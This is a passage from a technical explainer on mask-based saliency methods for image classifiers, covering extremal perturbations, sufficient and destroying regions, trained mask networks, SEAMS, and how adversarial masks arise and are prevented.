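Enforcing the area is harder than it looks. If the search only has to match the average mask value, it can set every pixel to 0.4 and keep nothing properly. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi instead sort the mask values and compare them with the sorted values of an ideal mask, which has $(1-a)n$ zeros followed by $an$ ones:

$$R_a(m) = \lVert \text{sort}(m) - (0, \dots, 0, 1, \dots, 1) \rVert^2$$

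Suppose a mask has five pixels with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, and the target area is 40%. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.51. The penalty pushes the 0.6 down and the 0.7 up. A uniform mask of 0.4 has the right average, but its penalty is 1.20. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps. This weight still has to be chosen, but once it is large enough to enforce the target area, its exact value has little effect on the mask.

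The smooth family comes from a small mask $\bar m$ and a kernel $k$ that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u - v)\,\bar m(v)$$

Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, so removing one cell in the 2017 method removed only about a third of the original at the cell's centre. Taking the maximum instead leaves a value of 1 at 1, and the mask still never changes faster than the kernel does. The search uses a softened maximum so that the gradient reaches more than one cell. The paper prints the kernel's exponent without a minus sign, which would make the kernel grow with distance.

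### Results with fixed areas

In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% of the image gave a higher logit than keeping all of it. Blurring the best 20% lowered the logit about as far as blurring everything.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also tested whether the logit rises steadily with the area, up to $a^*$. It did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence monotonically. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with their six areas, an image whose threshold area is 5 or 10% has no two smaller areas to compare and passes automatically. The search also picks the best mask at every size, and a larger mask can usually include the smaller one plus a region that does not lower the logit, so its logit should usually be at least as high.

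They ran the pointing game on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. A mask with values near 0 or 1 has no single highest point, so they added up the masks for four region sizes and blurred the sum. A pixel that appears in all four masks then ranks highest, which removes the ties that hurt the 2017 method.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
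|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 58.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations score best in only one column, but they beat RISE in all four. For a single heat map, they offer little advantage over Grad-CAM, which needs one backward pass. They are more useful for showing how much of an image the classifier needs and which parts it needs first.

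The same area constraint works on a network's internal channels. In one 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet, keeping 25 channels was enough to match the original logit for one photograph.

In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) restrict the mask much further, to a single closed outline around a movable centre. A short Fourier series gives the outline's distance from the centre in each direction, so an outline with $K$ wave terms needs only $2K + 3$ numbers instead of a value for each of hundreds of cells. The region can't break into fragments, and one can still fix its area. They compared the outlines with extremal perturbations on 100 ImageNet photographs, measuring the share of each map that fell inside the annotated object. The extremal perturbations scored higher on an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.806 against 0.779), while the outlines scored higher on DINO, a transformer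 trained without labels (0.814 against 0.758). Outlines suit pictures with one compact object but fit long, thin objects badly, even when the search places several outlines at once.

### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal distinguish the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, from the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. Their example is a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region was tiny and showed little more than part of one seal's whiskered face. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier's "seal" score stayed above 90%. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence from all the seals.

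If a sufficient region still produces the original label when more of the picture is shown, then every destroying region must overlap every sufficient region. Otherwise, removing the destroying region would leave some sufficient region fully visible, and the classifier would still give the original label. This is why the destroying region has to reach all the seals, just as the deletion game had to blur both dogs.

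The sufficient region isn't always the smaller of the two:

| What the classifier needs to see | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five seals | One seal | All five seals |
| A head and a body together | Head and body | Whichever is smaller |

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove the overlap result for monotonic classifiers, whose label never changes when more of the picture is shown, but also show that real image classifiers are not monotonic. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, and showing the full photograph changed it back to "ladybug". This is consistent with the steady rise that Fong, Patrick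 and Vedaldi measured, because they compared the best region of each size, and the enlarged set of pixels here was not the best of its size.

Separate sufficient regions also occur in pictures of a single object. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original score. For 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough. They report about two non-overlapping sufficient regions per image, but their breakdown has only one for 79% of the images, which implies an average nearer 1.2. Even so, close to a fifth of the images have at least two such regions, and a map of only one would mislead a reader about the other. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a small patch was enough to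 classify an object but removing it didn't lower the score.

The answer also depends on what "sufficient" means. Kelly and Chockler found that about 4% of the pixels were enough, on average, to produce the original label. A set that also matched the original score, and whose removal changed the label, needed about 53%. In one example, a photograph of a washbasin had a score of 0.6, but the pixels sufficient for the label had a score of 0.04. A larger set reached 0.757, and adding more of the picture brought the score back to 0.6. A claim that a classifier needs only 4% of an image therefore means little without the score those pixels produce.

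### A network that draws the mask

Dabkowski and Gal wanted one region that is both sufficient and destroying. Their objective has four terms:

$$\lambda_1\,\text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\bar{m} - \log f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big) + \lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(x; 1 - m)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

The first penalises total variation, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values. The second penalises the average mask value $\bar m$. The third keeps the score high when only the region is visible, and the fourth makes it low when only the rest is visible.

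They set $\lambda_3$ to 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ to 0.3. The small exponent keeps the fourth term sensitive to changes in scores that are already low. Reducing the remaining score from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the term by 0.63, compared with only 0.045 if the exponent were 1.

A search could minimise this objective for each image separately. Dabkowski and Gal object that such searches usually take more than 100 steps and fit the mask too closely to one picture. They trained a second network to produce the mask in a single pass:

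1. A ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet and kept fixed, turns the picture into feature maps at several scales.
2. The network compares the coarsest map with a learned list of numbers for the requested class, and suppresses the locations that don't match.
3. Further layers enlarge the result step by step and use the finer feature maps to sharpen its edges.
4. Training on 250,000 photographs adjusts these layers to minimise the four-term objective for the classifier under study.

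The first version learned to ignore the requested class, because the label always matched the picture and masking the most prominent object was enough. Dabkowski and Gal therefore gave the network a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area penalty. An empty mask minimizes that penalty, so the network has to detect whether the requested class is present. In one of their examples, requesting "Irish setter" for a picture without one produced no mask.

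The trained network handles more than 100 images a second. Training requires the classifier's gradients, but generating a mask afterwards doesn't require the classifier. The localisation error on ImageNet was 36.7% for masks trained on a ResNet-50, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 39.8% for AlexNet. On GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi's masks had an error of 43.1%, and a box in the centre of the picture had an error of 46.3%. A network trained on hand-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%.

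The masks may localise objects well because the mask network, trained on 250,000 photographs, has learned to outline whole objects even when the classifier uses only parts of them. Masks for AlexNet were larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which suggests that they reflect the classifier to some extent. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean either that the two classifiers use similar regions or that the mask network outlines objects regardless of the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a mask network from scratch on small CIFAR-10 images and got clear masks, so the method doesn't depend on the pretrained ResNet. They acknowledge that the mask network may have biases of its own. One can check an individual mask by running the classifier on the masked picture.

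Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network that draws masks for all classes in one pass. They changed the sorted-area constraint to set a minimum and a maximum mask area, and trained the network to make the classifier's prediction from everything outside the mask as uncertain as possible. To test whether masks were specific to a class, they applied either the "cat" mask or the "dog" mask to VOC pictures containing cats. The table gives a VGG-16's average "cat" score, which was 72.8% without a mask.

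| Source of the mask | "Cat" mask | "Dog" mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's objective, in Stalder and colleagues' network | 72.6% | 59.2% |

The last row shows a problem with masks that keep too much of the picture. They preserve the score well, but so does the mask for the wrong animal. Dabkowski and Gal's original network could not handle several labels per picture, so this result applies to their objective rather than their full system.

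Stalder and colleagues' masks for the class "train" also included the tracks, probably because the classifier uses them, since the other methods they tried marked the tracks too. Their training uses the true labels and assumes the classifier is accurate. It also works less well in some cases, such as for a ResNet-50 on COCO, where their masks agreed with human outlines on 65.3% of pixels, while an empty mask agreed on 70.4%.

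### Scoring a mask by its crop

The saliency metric that Chang and colleagues used to compare replacements comes from Dabkowski and Gal, and weighs the area of the tightest crop around the highlighted region against the crop's score. Halving the area improves the result by 0.69, and halving the score worsens it by the same amount. They used a crop because a mask can add artificial patterns that alter the score, while a rectangular crop leaves no room for them. For GoogLeNet:

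| Region | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1.366 |
| Box in the centre | 0.645 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| Trained mask network | 0.318 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |

If a classifier needs two small objects in opposite corners, the rectangular crop covers nearly the whole picture, however precise the mask is. Enlarging a long, narrow crop to a square also distorts its contents.

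Replacing the crop with the mask itself removes these problems but makes the metric easier to exploit. Stalder and colleagues tried this and noted that the metric can favour very small masks. With a VGG-16 on VOC, an empty mask scored −0.85, better than extremal perturbations at −0.77 and RISE at −0.82. Masks from iGOS++, which optimises preservation and deletion together, scored −1.88, far better than the objects' true outlines at −0.98.

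### SEAMS: preserving any output of the network

In *What Pixels Are Enough*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present SEAMS, a method whose masks can preserve any output $g$ from which gradients can be computed, not just a class score. They tried three outputs: the score of one class, the embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the whole image), and the separate numbers for each patch.

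SEAMS learns one value $\ell$ per pixel, together with a budget $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It makes the pixel values positive, scales them so that their average is $\alpha$, and cuts off anything above 1:

$$v = \log(1 + e^{\ell}), \qquad m = \min\left(\frac{\alpha\, v}{\text{mean}(v)},\, 1\right)$$

Raising one pixel lowers all the others, so the pixels compete for the budget and most end up near 0 or 1. The removed part of the picture gets a mixture of two replacements, a heavily distorted copy of the photograph and a heavily blurred one:

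$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + d \odot x_{\text{distorted}} + (1 - m - d) \odot x_{\text{blurred}}, \qquad d = \min(1 - m, \alpha)$$

The distorted copy is rotated, warped and recoloured, which stops the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The blurred copy keeps the rough layout. The search then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2 + 2\alpha,$$

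where $A$ is a random crop, rotation or colour change. The weight of 2 on the budget stays the same for every network and output, so SEAMS still has a size penalty, but no one tunes it for each picture.

For a photograph of a sundae, a small transformer gave "ice cream" a score of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" selected the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" selected the brown sauce, each with a budget below 2% of the image. The mask that preserved the embedding needed a budget of about 10% and covered both. In pictures with many strawberries or monitors, SEAMS typically kept one or a few of them, as expected from a search for sufficient evidence.

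Trędowicz and colleagues compared the method with others on a standard transformer, ViT-B/16. They kept the highest-ranked pixels and filled in the rest by noisy linear imputation, then ran a second test in which they removed the highest-ranked pixels first. The entries are average scores for the correct class. DAVE is a gradient-based method for transformers. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

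| Method | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 20% kept (higher is better) | Top pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 80.2% | 39.7% |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% | 75.3% | 51.2% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 67.5% | 27.4% |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7% | 47.7% | 44.4% |

SEAMS is best at finding small sufficient regions, while iGOS++ is better at finding destroying regions, whose removal hurts the classification. On DeiT-III, a transformer with a different training recipe, SEAMS reached 76.3% with the top 10% kept.

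The scores in the first column depend partly on how the test fills in the removed pixels. Imputation can rebuild much of a photograph from scattered pixels, but not from one solid block. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave an average score of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 13.5% for a box in the centre. Extremal perturbations select compact regions, so their low score may be due more to the shape of those regions than to the evidence they select.

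SEAMS also worked with unchanged settings on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Adding pixels in ranked order gave an average score of 0.775, compared with 0.822 for a transformer of similar size, and removing them gave about 0.26 for both. But the two networks' masks hardly overlapped. For class scores, the shared area was only 13% of the combined area, while repeated runs on the same network gave about 60%. Random variation in the search can't explain that gap, so the networks probably use different evidence. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, likewise found that minimal sufficient sets differ in size and position between architectures, and that misclassified images tend to have larger ones.

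Whether a SEAMS mask is sufficient depends on what replaces the rest of the image. On ten photographs, the average class score was 0.934 when the area around the mask was blurred and 0.682 when it was grey, so the blurred surroundings supplied part of the evidence. For a photograph of a coucal, a type of bird, the scores were 1.000 and 0.261.

### Cost and choice

In Trędowicz and colleagues' benchmark, one explanation took 40 seconds with extremal perturbations, 49 with SEAMS and 22 with iGOS++. At 40 seconds each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 23 days. Dabkowski and Gal's network would need about eight minutes once trained. Training a mask network therefore makes sense for video or large collections, provided that the classifier is accurate and stays in use. For a few puzzling images, it is better to search for a mask for each one separately, since a trained network reflects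 what usually matters and may miss what is unusual about one image.

Of the search methods, extremal perturbations are suited to measuring how the score grows with the visible area, or to comparing images at equal area. SEAMS is suited to studying embeddings or finding which small set of pixels is sufficient. Running SEAMS for 50 steps instead of 500 shortened the search to 4.9 seconds per image and improved its result with the top 10% of pixels kept (from 73.1% to 79.6% on 100 images). Longer searches do worse here because they concentrate the mask on so few pixels that the rest have no useful ranking.

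All of these methods need gradients at some stage. TRACE, a random search by Gu and colleagues, works with classifiers that return only scores, and it also fixes the number of regions. It can maximize either the score with the regions visible, which measures sufficiency, or a weighted sum of that score and the drop when the regions are hidden. The weighted sum requires running the classifier twice for each candidate.

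### Regions whose blurring raises a score

A classifier may also be unsure because part of the picture counts against a class. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (Kang, Jung and Lee, 2019) reversed the deletion game by searching for small regions that raise a class's score when blurred. In one photograph, blurring a man's moustache raised the score for "abaya", a women's robe. In another, a network preferred "tusker" to "African elephant", and blurring the ends of the tusks reversed the order.

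With only the usual penalties on area and total variation, the search gave a different mask on every run. Kang and colleagues suspect the softmax is the cause, since a class's score rises either when its own logit rises or when the others fall. They tried two extra penalties, and both gave consistent masks. The first discourages changes in the average logit of the other classes, so the search finds regions that lower the target class's own logit. The second discourages changes in the target's logit, so the search finds evidence of competing classes. In a photograph of a mobile home, the first version blurred the windows and the second blurred parts of a truck.

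The first penalty doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because it constrains only an average. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the logit of one strong competitor could fall by 5 while the other 998 each rise by 0.005, and the average would hardly change. Blurring the tusks may therefore have worked by lowering the logit for "tusker" rather than by raising the one for "African elephant". Comparing the two logits before and after the blur would show which happened.

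On 1,000 photographs, Kang and colleagues measured how much of the possible increase in the top class's score the blur achieved:

$$\frac{f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}}}{1 - f_{\text{before}}}$$

The average was about 49% for VGG-19 and 45% for ResNet-18, with less than 4% of the pixels strongly marked. The paper gives no comparison with randomly placed blur, and the search maximises the same score that the test measures. An effect of this size can also occur without a search for it, since altering the box over the truck's bumper achieved 47% of the possible increase.

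## When the mask becomes an adversarial example

Nearly all the searches described so far restrict the mask's shape, for instance by penalising rough masks or enlarging a low-resolution mask. Without such a restriction, a search tends to return an adversarial mask, which lowers the score by exploiting the network's weaknesses instead of removing the evidence for the class.

### Why the cheapest mask is an attack

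Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels. Each one either adds 0.01 to the score or subtracts 0.01 from it, and contributes nothing once removed.

| Part of the image | Positive pixels | Negative pixels | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Background | 22,500 | 22,500 | 0 |
| Whole image | 25,500 | 24,500 | 10 |

The background's contributions cancel, so all the net evidence comes from the object. Removing the whole object lowers the score from 10 to 0. The area penalty is the sum of $1 - m$ over all the pixels, which is 5,000 for this mask.

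There is a much cheaper way to get the same result. The positive pixels together contribute 255, so dimming each of them by 10/255, or about 4%, also brings the score to zero. This mask costs

$$25{,}500 \times \frac{10}{255} = 1{,}000.$$

A person would hardly notice the dimming, and 88% of the dimmed pixels are in the background.

Such masks come out faint because of the gradient, not the penalty, which would be the same for removing 1,000 positive pixels completely. At the intact picture, every positive pixel has the same derivative, so the search dims them all together. The negative pixels stay at 1, the highest value a mask allows. The score reaches zero long before any pixel has visibly changed.

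Raising the penalty $\lambda$ for removing a pixel doesn't help either, because any penalty high enough to rule out the attack also rules out removing the object. Removing the object lowers the score by 0.002 per pixel, so it stops being worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.002. The attack, which dims the positive pixels, remains worthwhile until $\lambda$ reaches 0.01.

Masks can also make this classifier support the opposite label. Keeping only the 24,500 negative pixels gives a score of −245.

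### Swirls, marks in the sky and a vanished cat

Fong and Vedaldi found adversarial masks in their own experiments. Their mask for a photograph of a cup had intricate swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture. The search for this mask combined blur, flat colour and noise, with penalties at a tenth of their default weights. The default weights don't guarantee a sensible mask either, because the search that marked the sky instead of deleting the pole used them, with flat colour. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* identifies the pole as a maypole and uses the picture to illustrate a drawback of the method.

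Dabkowski and Gal show a case much closer to the linear example. Their classifier confidently labelled a photograph "tabby cat", but no longer gave that label after a mask made a barely visible change to the picture.

The preservation game has the same problem. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) ran it without any smoothness constraint on a photograph of a barn. The resulting mask contained an artificial barn, with edges that aren't in the photograph.

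### Jitter, total variation and coarse masks

Jitter blocks patterns that work only when exactly aligned with the picture. In the linear example, if positive and negative pixels are randomly mixed, the faint mask removes about 0.2 instead of 10 after a one-pixel shift, while the object mask still removes about 9.9.

But the search can adapt to the jitter, because shifts of 0 to 3 pixels in each direction give only 16 positions. A mask tuned to the average over all 16 can remove 10 with a penalty of about 1,750, still only about a third of the penalty for masking the object. Jitter also hides any real detail finer than the shifts.

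Penalising total variation blocks speckled masks, but how well depends on how one adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. The linear example has about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and in about half of them the faint mask dims one pixel and not the other.

| Penalty on each difference | Faint mask | Object mask (a sharp-edged square) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1,960 | 283 |
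| Squared | 77 | 283 |
| Cubed | 3 | 283 |

Only the plain difference penalises the faint mask more than the object mask. Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences by default, and Dabkowski and Gal square them. Both penalties work against sharp patterns, but by this arithmetic they do little against a faint one, so other remedies are needed.

Experiments show that total variation matters. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) optimize the mask for the deletion game using gradients averaged along the path from the current mask to a fully blurred picture. They also add random noise to the photograph during the search. They tested a VGG19 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing one component of the method at a time and measuring deletion and insertion, the average scores as the top-ranked pixels are removed or restored.

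| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask (lower is better) | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask (higher is better) | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without the total variation penalty, the fine mask destroyed the prediction slightly faster, but the pixels it marked were much less useful for restoring it, as one would expect of an adversarial mask. Removing the penalty hurt the 28 × 28 mask much less, because its coarse cells already rule out most fine patterns.

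The linear example shows how coarse cells do this. In a cell of 8 by 8 pixels, most of the positive and negative contributions cancel, and the search can no longer select only the positive ones. The smallest mask that removes 10 now takes about 50 cells, and about 60% of them lie on the object, compared with only 12% of the pixels dimmed by the faint mask. The other cells are background patches that happen to contain more positive pixels than negative ones. Cells 32 pixels wide would eliminate nearly all of these, but the mask could then show nothing smaller than 32 pixels.

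In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for linear classifiers. They randomly shuffle the pixels and allow only masks that keep one unbroken run of the shuffled pixels. If the run is long enough, then with high probability some run supports the classifier's own label and no run supports the opposite one. The run must be longer when the classifier's margin is smaller. The result holds because a long run averages over many pixels. It can't depend on the mask looking natural, because the pixels are shuffled.

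They also measured what smoothness gains and costs in practice, using two quantities. For each label $a$, a method produces a mask, and $g_a$ is that mask's insertion score for $a$. With $f_a$ as the score on the intact picture,

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g_a}{f_a},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f_a}{g_a},\, 1\right),$$

apart from small thresholds that stop negligible scores from dominating. Completeness is low if the mask can't reproduce a score the network gave. Soundness is low if the mask produces a score the network never gave. In one photograph, a network gave "desk" 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A weakly smoothed mask raised "desktop computer" to 0.29, for a soundness of 0.44. Stronger smoothing reduced this to 0.15, for a soundness of 0.89.

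Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence for smoothing masks than the fact that smooth masks look nicer. They measured soundness and completeness on 1,000 photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, taking the worst value over all labels for each picture. Making the total variation penalty ten times stronger raised average soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84. Optimising a mask four times coarser than the picture and then enlarging it, instead of optimising every pixel, raised soundness from 0.58 to 0.84 and lowered completeness from 0.86 to 0.84.

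Smoothing the mask still doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues used a total variation penalty to smooth masks that they generated for wrong labels on small CIFAR-10 images. One picture of a bird had a "frog" score of at most 0.00001, yet its "frog" mask had an insertion score of 0.71.

The main cost of smoothness is detail. If a child is playing a harp, a smooth mask can't keep the strings and remove the child behind them. Kolek and colleagues therefore mask the coefficients of a shearlet transform, which describes a picture as a sum of edges and textures at different scales and angles. They prove that for idealised continuous images, a mask of this kind can't create an edge that wasn't there. To test this on real pictures, they count the new edges:

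$$\text{hallucination score} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the masked picture but not in the original}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}$$

On 500 ImageNet photographs, this score was extremely high for unsmoothed pixel masks and close to zero for extremal perturbations. Shearlet masks scored moderately higher than extremal perturbations and took five times as long to compute. The score detects swirls and false barns, but a faint mask like the one in the linear example may not create an edge strong enough to count, so a low score doesn't prove that a mask isn't adversarial.

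### Random replacements, mask networks and averaging

Randomly changing the replacement during the search blocks patterns that rely on contrast with one colour. Gupta and colleagues fill the removed area with pixels from a random training photograph, so the part they keep must support the label alongside another picture's content. Compared with grey filling, this raised completeness from 0.64 to 0.84 and soundness from 0.76 to 0.84.

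Random replacements don't prevent the faint mask in the linear example. Dimming a pixel by 4% mixes in only 4% of the replacement, and for a linear classifier the average effect of many random replacements equals the effect of their average colour. The search that produced swirls on the cup also used three replacements together, though with weak penalties. Random replacements make the search noisier, since the same mask gets a different score each time.

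A trained mask network has to draw masks for many pictures with one set of weights, so it can't easily fit a pattern to the weaknesses of a single picture. Dabkowski and Gal say that their network could in theory still learn adversarial masks, but that this is hard in practice. They keep the total variation penalty and the random replacements during training. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which also trains mask networks, keeps a total variation penalty too, so it is unclear how much protection the network provides by itself. The drawback, as described earlier, is that the network's general tendencies can hide what is unusual about a picture.

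Averaging many masks can cancel adversarial patterns if they differ from mask to mask. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, describe the boundary between two classes as crinkled, with thin folds of one class reaching close to pictures of the other. A search that follows the gradient tends to run along such a fold. Separate masks land in different folds but tend to agree on the evidence that matters, so the average keeps that evidence. RISE benefits from this because it averages over thousands of random masks. Averaging helps less if every search makes the same mistake, as in the linear example, where every search that starts from the intact picture returns the same faint mask. Sagemüller and Verdier also warn that without smoothing, the adversarial patterns overwhelm the average and the result looks like noise.

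### How much smoothing is enough

Nobody can tell in advance how smooth a mask has to be. Sagemüller and Verdier offer a way of judging it from the classifier's scores. Their method optimises a whole series of masks, an ablation path, instead of a single one. The mask $m_t$ removes a share $t$ of the picture, and anything removed stays removed as $t$ grows from 0 to 1. The simplest version maximises

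$$P = \int_0^1 f_c\big(m_t \odot x + (1 - m_t) \odot r\big)\, dt,$$

the average score along the path. A high value means that the classifier keeps its label while most of the picture disappears.

A value close to 1 is suspicious, because it means the label survives until almost nothing is left. Sagemüller and Verdier explained a ResNet-50's classifications of 100 COCO photographs, smoothing every mask with a Gaussian filter after each step and varying the filter's width. They optimised two similar paths together, one to keep the label and one to destroy it. With narrow filters, a separate group of paths had very high scores. This group vanished once the filter reached 5 pixels, and accuracy in the pointing game peaked at 7 pixels. They conclude that these paths were adversarial. They identified them only by their high scores, but the rise in pointing accuracy supports the conclusion. The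 test needs no hand-drawn object outlines, so one can use it to choose a filter for medical scans or other unannotated pictures.

Smoothing the mask too much also causes errors. In a photograph of a dog, a strongly smoothed mask moved into a corner, with its peak in front of the dog's nose. When a blob is in a corner, most of its sloping edge lies outside the picture, where it isn't counted. In another version of the method, this effect made pointing accuracy fall steadily as the filter widened, until Sagemüller and Verdier suppressed the mask near the picture's border.

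Optimising the two paths together also made the results more stable, because an adversarial pattern would have to work for both. On the 100 photographs, joint optimisation scored 48.3% in the pointing game, compared with 30.2% for a single path under similar smoothing. On 1,000 photographs, however, it scored 49.3%, well below Grad-CAM's 57.1%, so the method is more useful for its stability test than for its heat maps.

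### FGVis: allowing only features that were already there

All these remedies limit the mask or blur what the search can see, and most of them sacrifice detail. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, limit what happens inside the classifier instead. Their method, FGVis, treats each neuron as a detector for some feature at some place, such as an edge or part of an object. A neuron may be active in the explanation only as far as the original image activated it. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the original image and $h_i(e)$ its activation on the masked one, the rule is

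$$\min\big(0, h_i(x)\big) \;\le\; h_i(e) \;\le\; \max\big(0, h_i(x)\big).$$

With the common ReLU activation, which is never negative, this means a value between 0 and the original one.

One could enforce the rule by cutting off activations that break it, but the result would be a different network from the one that needs explaining. Wagner and colleagues leave the forward pass alone and change only the gradient that guides the search:

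1. Run the original image and store every activation.
2. Run the masked image through the unmodified network.
3. On the way back, set the gradient to zero at each neuron whose activation is outside its limits, and pass it on unchanged at the others.
4. Update the mask and repeat.

Suppose a neuron had an activation of 2 on the original image. If the mask lowers the activation to 1.5, the gradient passes through the neuron as usual. If the mask raises it to 2.3, the gradient stops there, so it no longer pushes the activation higher. A neuron that was inactive on the original image likewise passes no gradient if the mask activates it. The rule keeps the gradient from encouraging new features, but it does not strictly prevent them, because it does not limit activations in the forward pass.

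The rule has no settings to tune, and the mask needs no smoothing. FGVis gives every pixel three mask values, one per colour channel, and its masks can follow the wires of a fence. They can also show when colour matters. Explanations for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans did not consistently keep the car's colour. Wagner and colleagues tested this by swapping the colour channels in correctly classified photographs. After the swap, 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The sample was small, with 42 school buses and 21 minivans, but the difference is large and the test doesn't depend on masks.

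To test whether the rule stops attacks, Wagner and colleagues asked for explanations of things that weren't in the picture. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the network gave the correct class a score of at least 0.995, and chose the least likely class as the target. The search started with the whole photograph replaced by plain grey and restored parts of it to raise the target's score, with no penalty on area. For a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the search without the rule produced a picture that the network labelled "limousine" with a score of 1, while the explanation stayed empty when the rule was applied.

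They repeated the test with a completely black image and 998 target classes. A mask can draw on a black image because it blends the black with grey, separately for each colour. Anything the network recognises in the result must come from the mask.

| Network | Photographs, no rule | Photographs, FGVis rule | Black image, no rule | Black image, FGVis rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
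| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The entries show how often the search produced the absent class. Without the rule, it did so every time. An unrestricted explanation of the correct class is therefore also hard to trust, since the same search could have produced it without using the object. The agama's own explanation was much sparser without the rule, which suggests that the mask was adding structures there too.

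In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran the black-image test with a different search. Without restrictions, the search produced the requested class for 92.8 to 100% of targets on six networks, including a vision transformer. The FGVis rule reduced this to 0.1% on the four networks where they tried it. Their own stricter rule, which blocks any update that would move an activation further from its original value in either direction, kept the rate at 0.1% or less on all six. But a one-sided variant of that rule failed for about 95% of targets on VGG16 and 94% on AlexNet, although it worked on ResNet-50. Small changes to such a rule can therefore make it ineffective, so it needs testing on each network.

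These tests concern searches that add evidence. The FGVis rule offers less protection against masks that selectively weaken evidence already present, because it always allows an activation to fall towards zero. The linear example has no hidden neurons to limit, so the rule would allow the faint mask. FGVis scored 0.064 on deletion with ResNet-50, better than RISE's 0.108, but Qi and colleagues point out that adversarial masks also score well on deletion.

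The rule can also block real effects of removing a region. If the region suppressed a neuron in the original image, removing it may activate that neuron, but FGVis blocks that activation. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied FGVis to newer convolutional networks and transformers and got smoother, denser explanations than for older convolutional networks. It offers only example pictures, so it doesn't show whether those explanations are more accurate.

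### Signs of an adversarial mask

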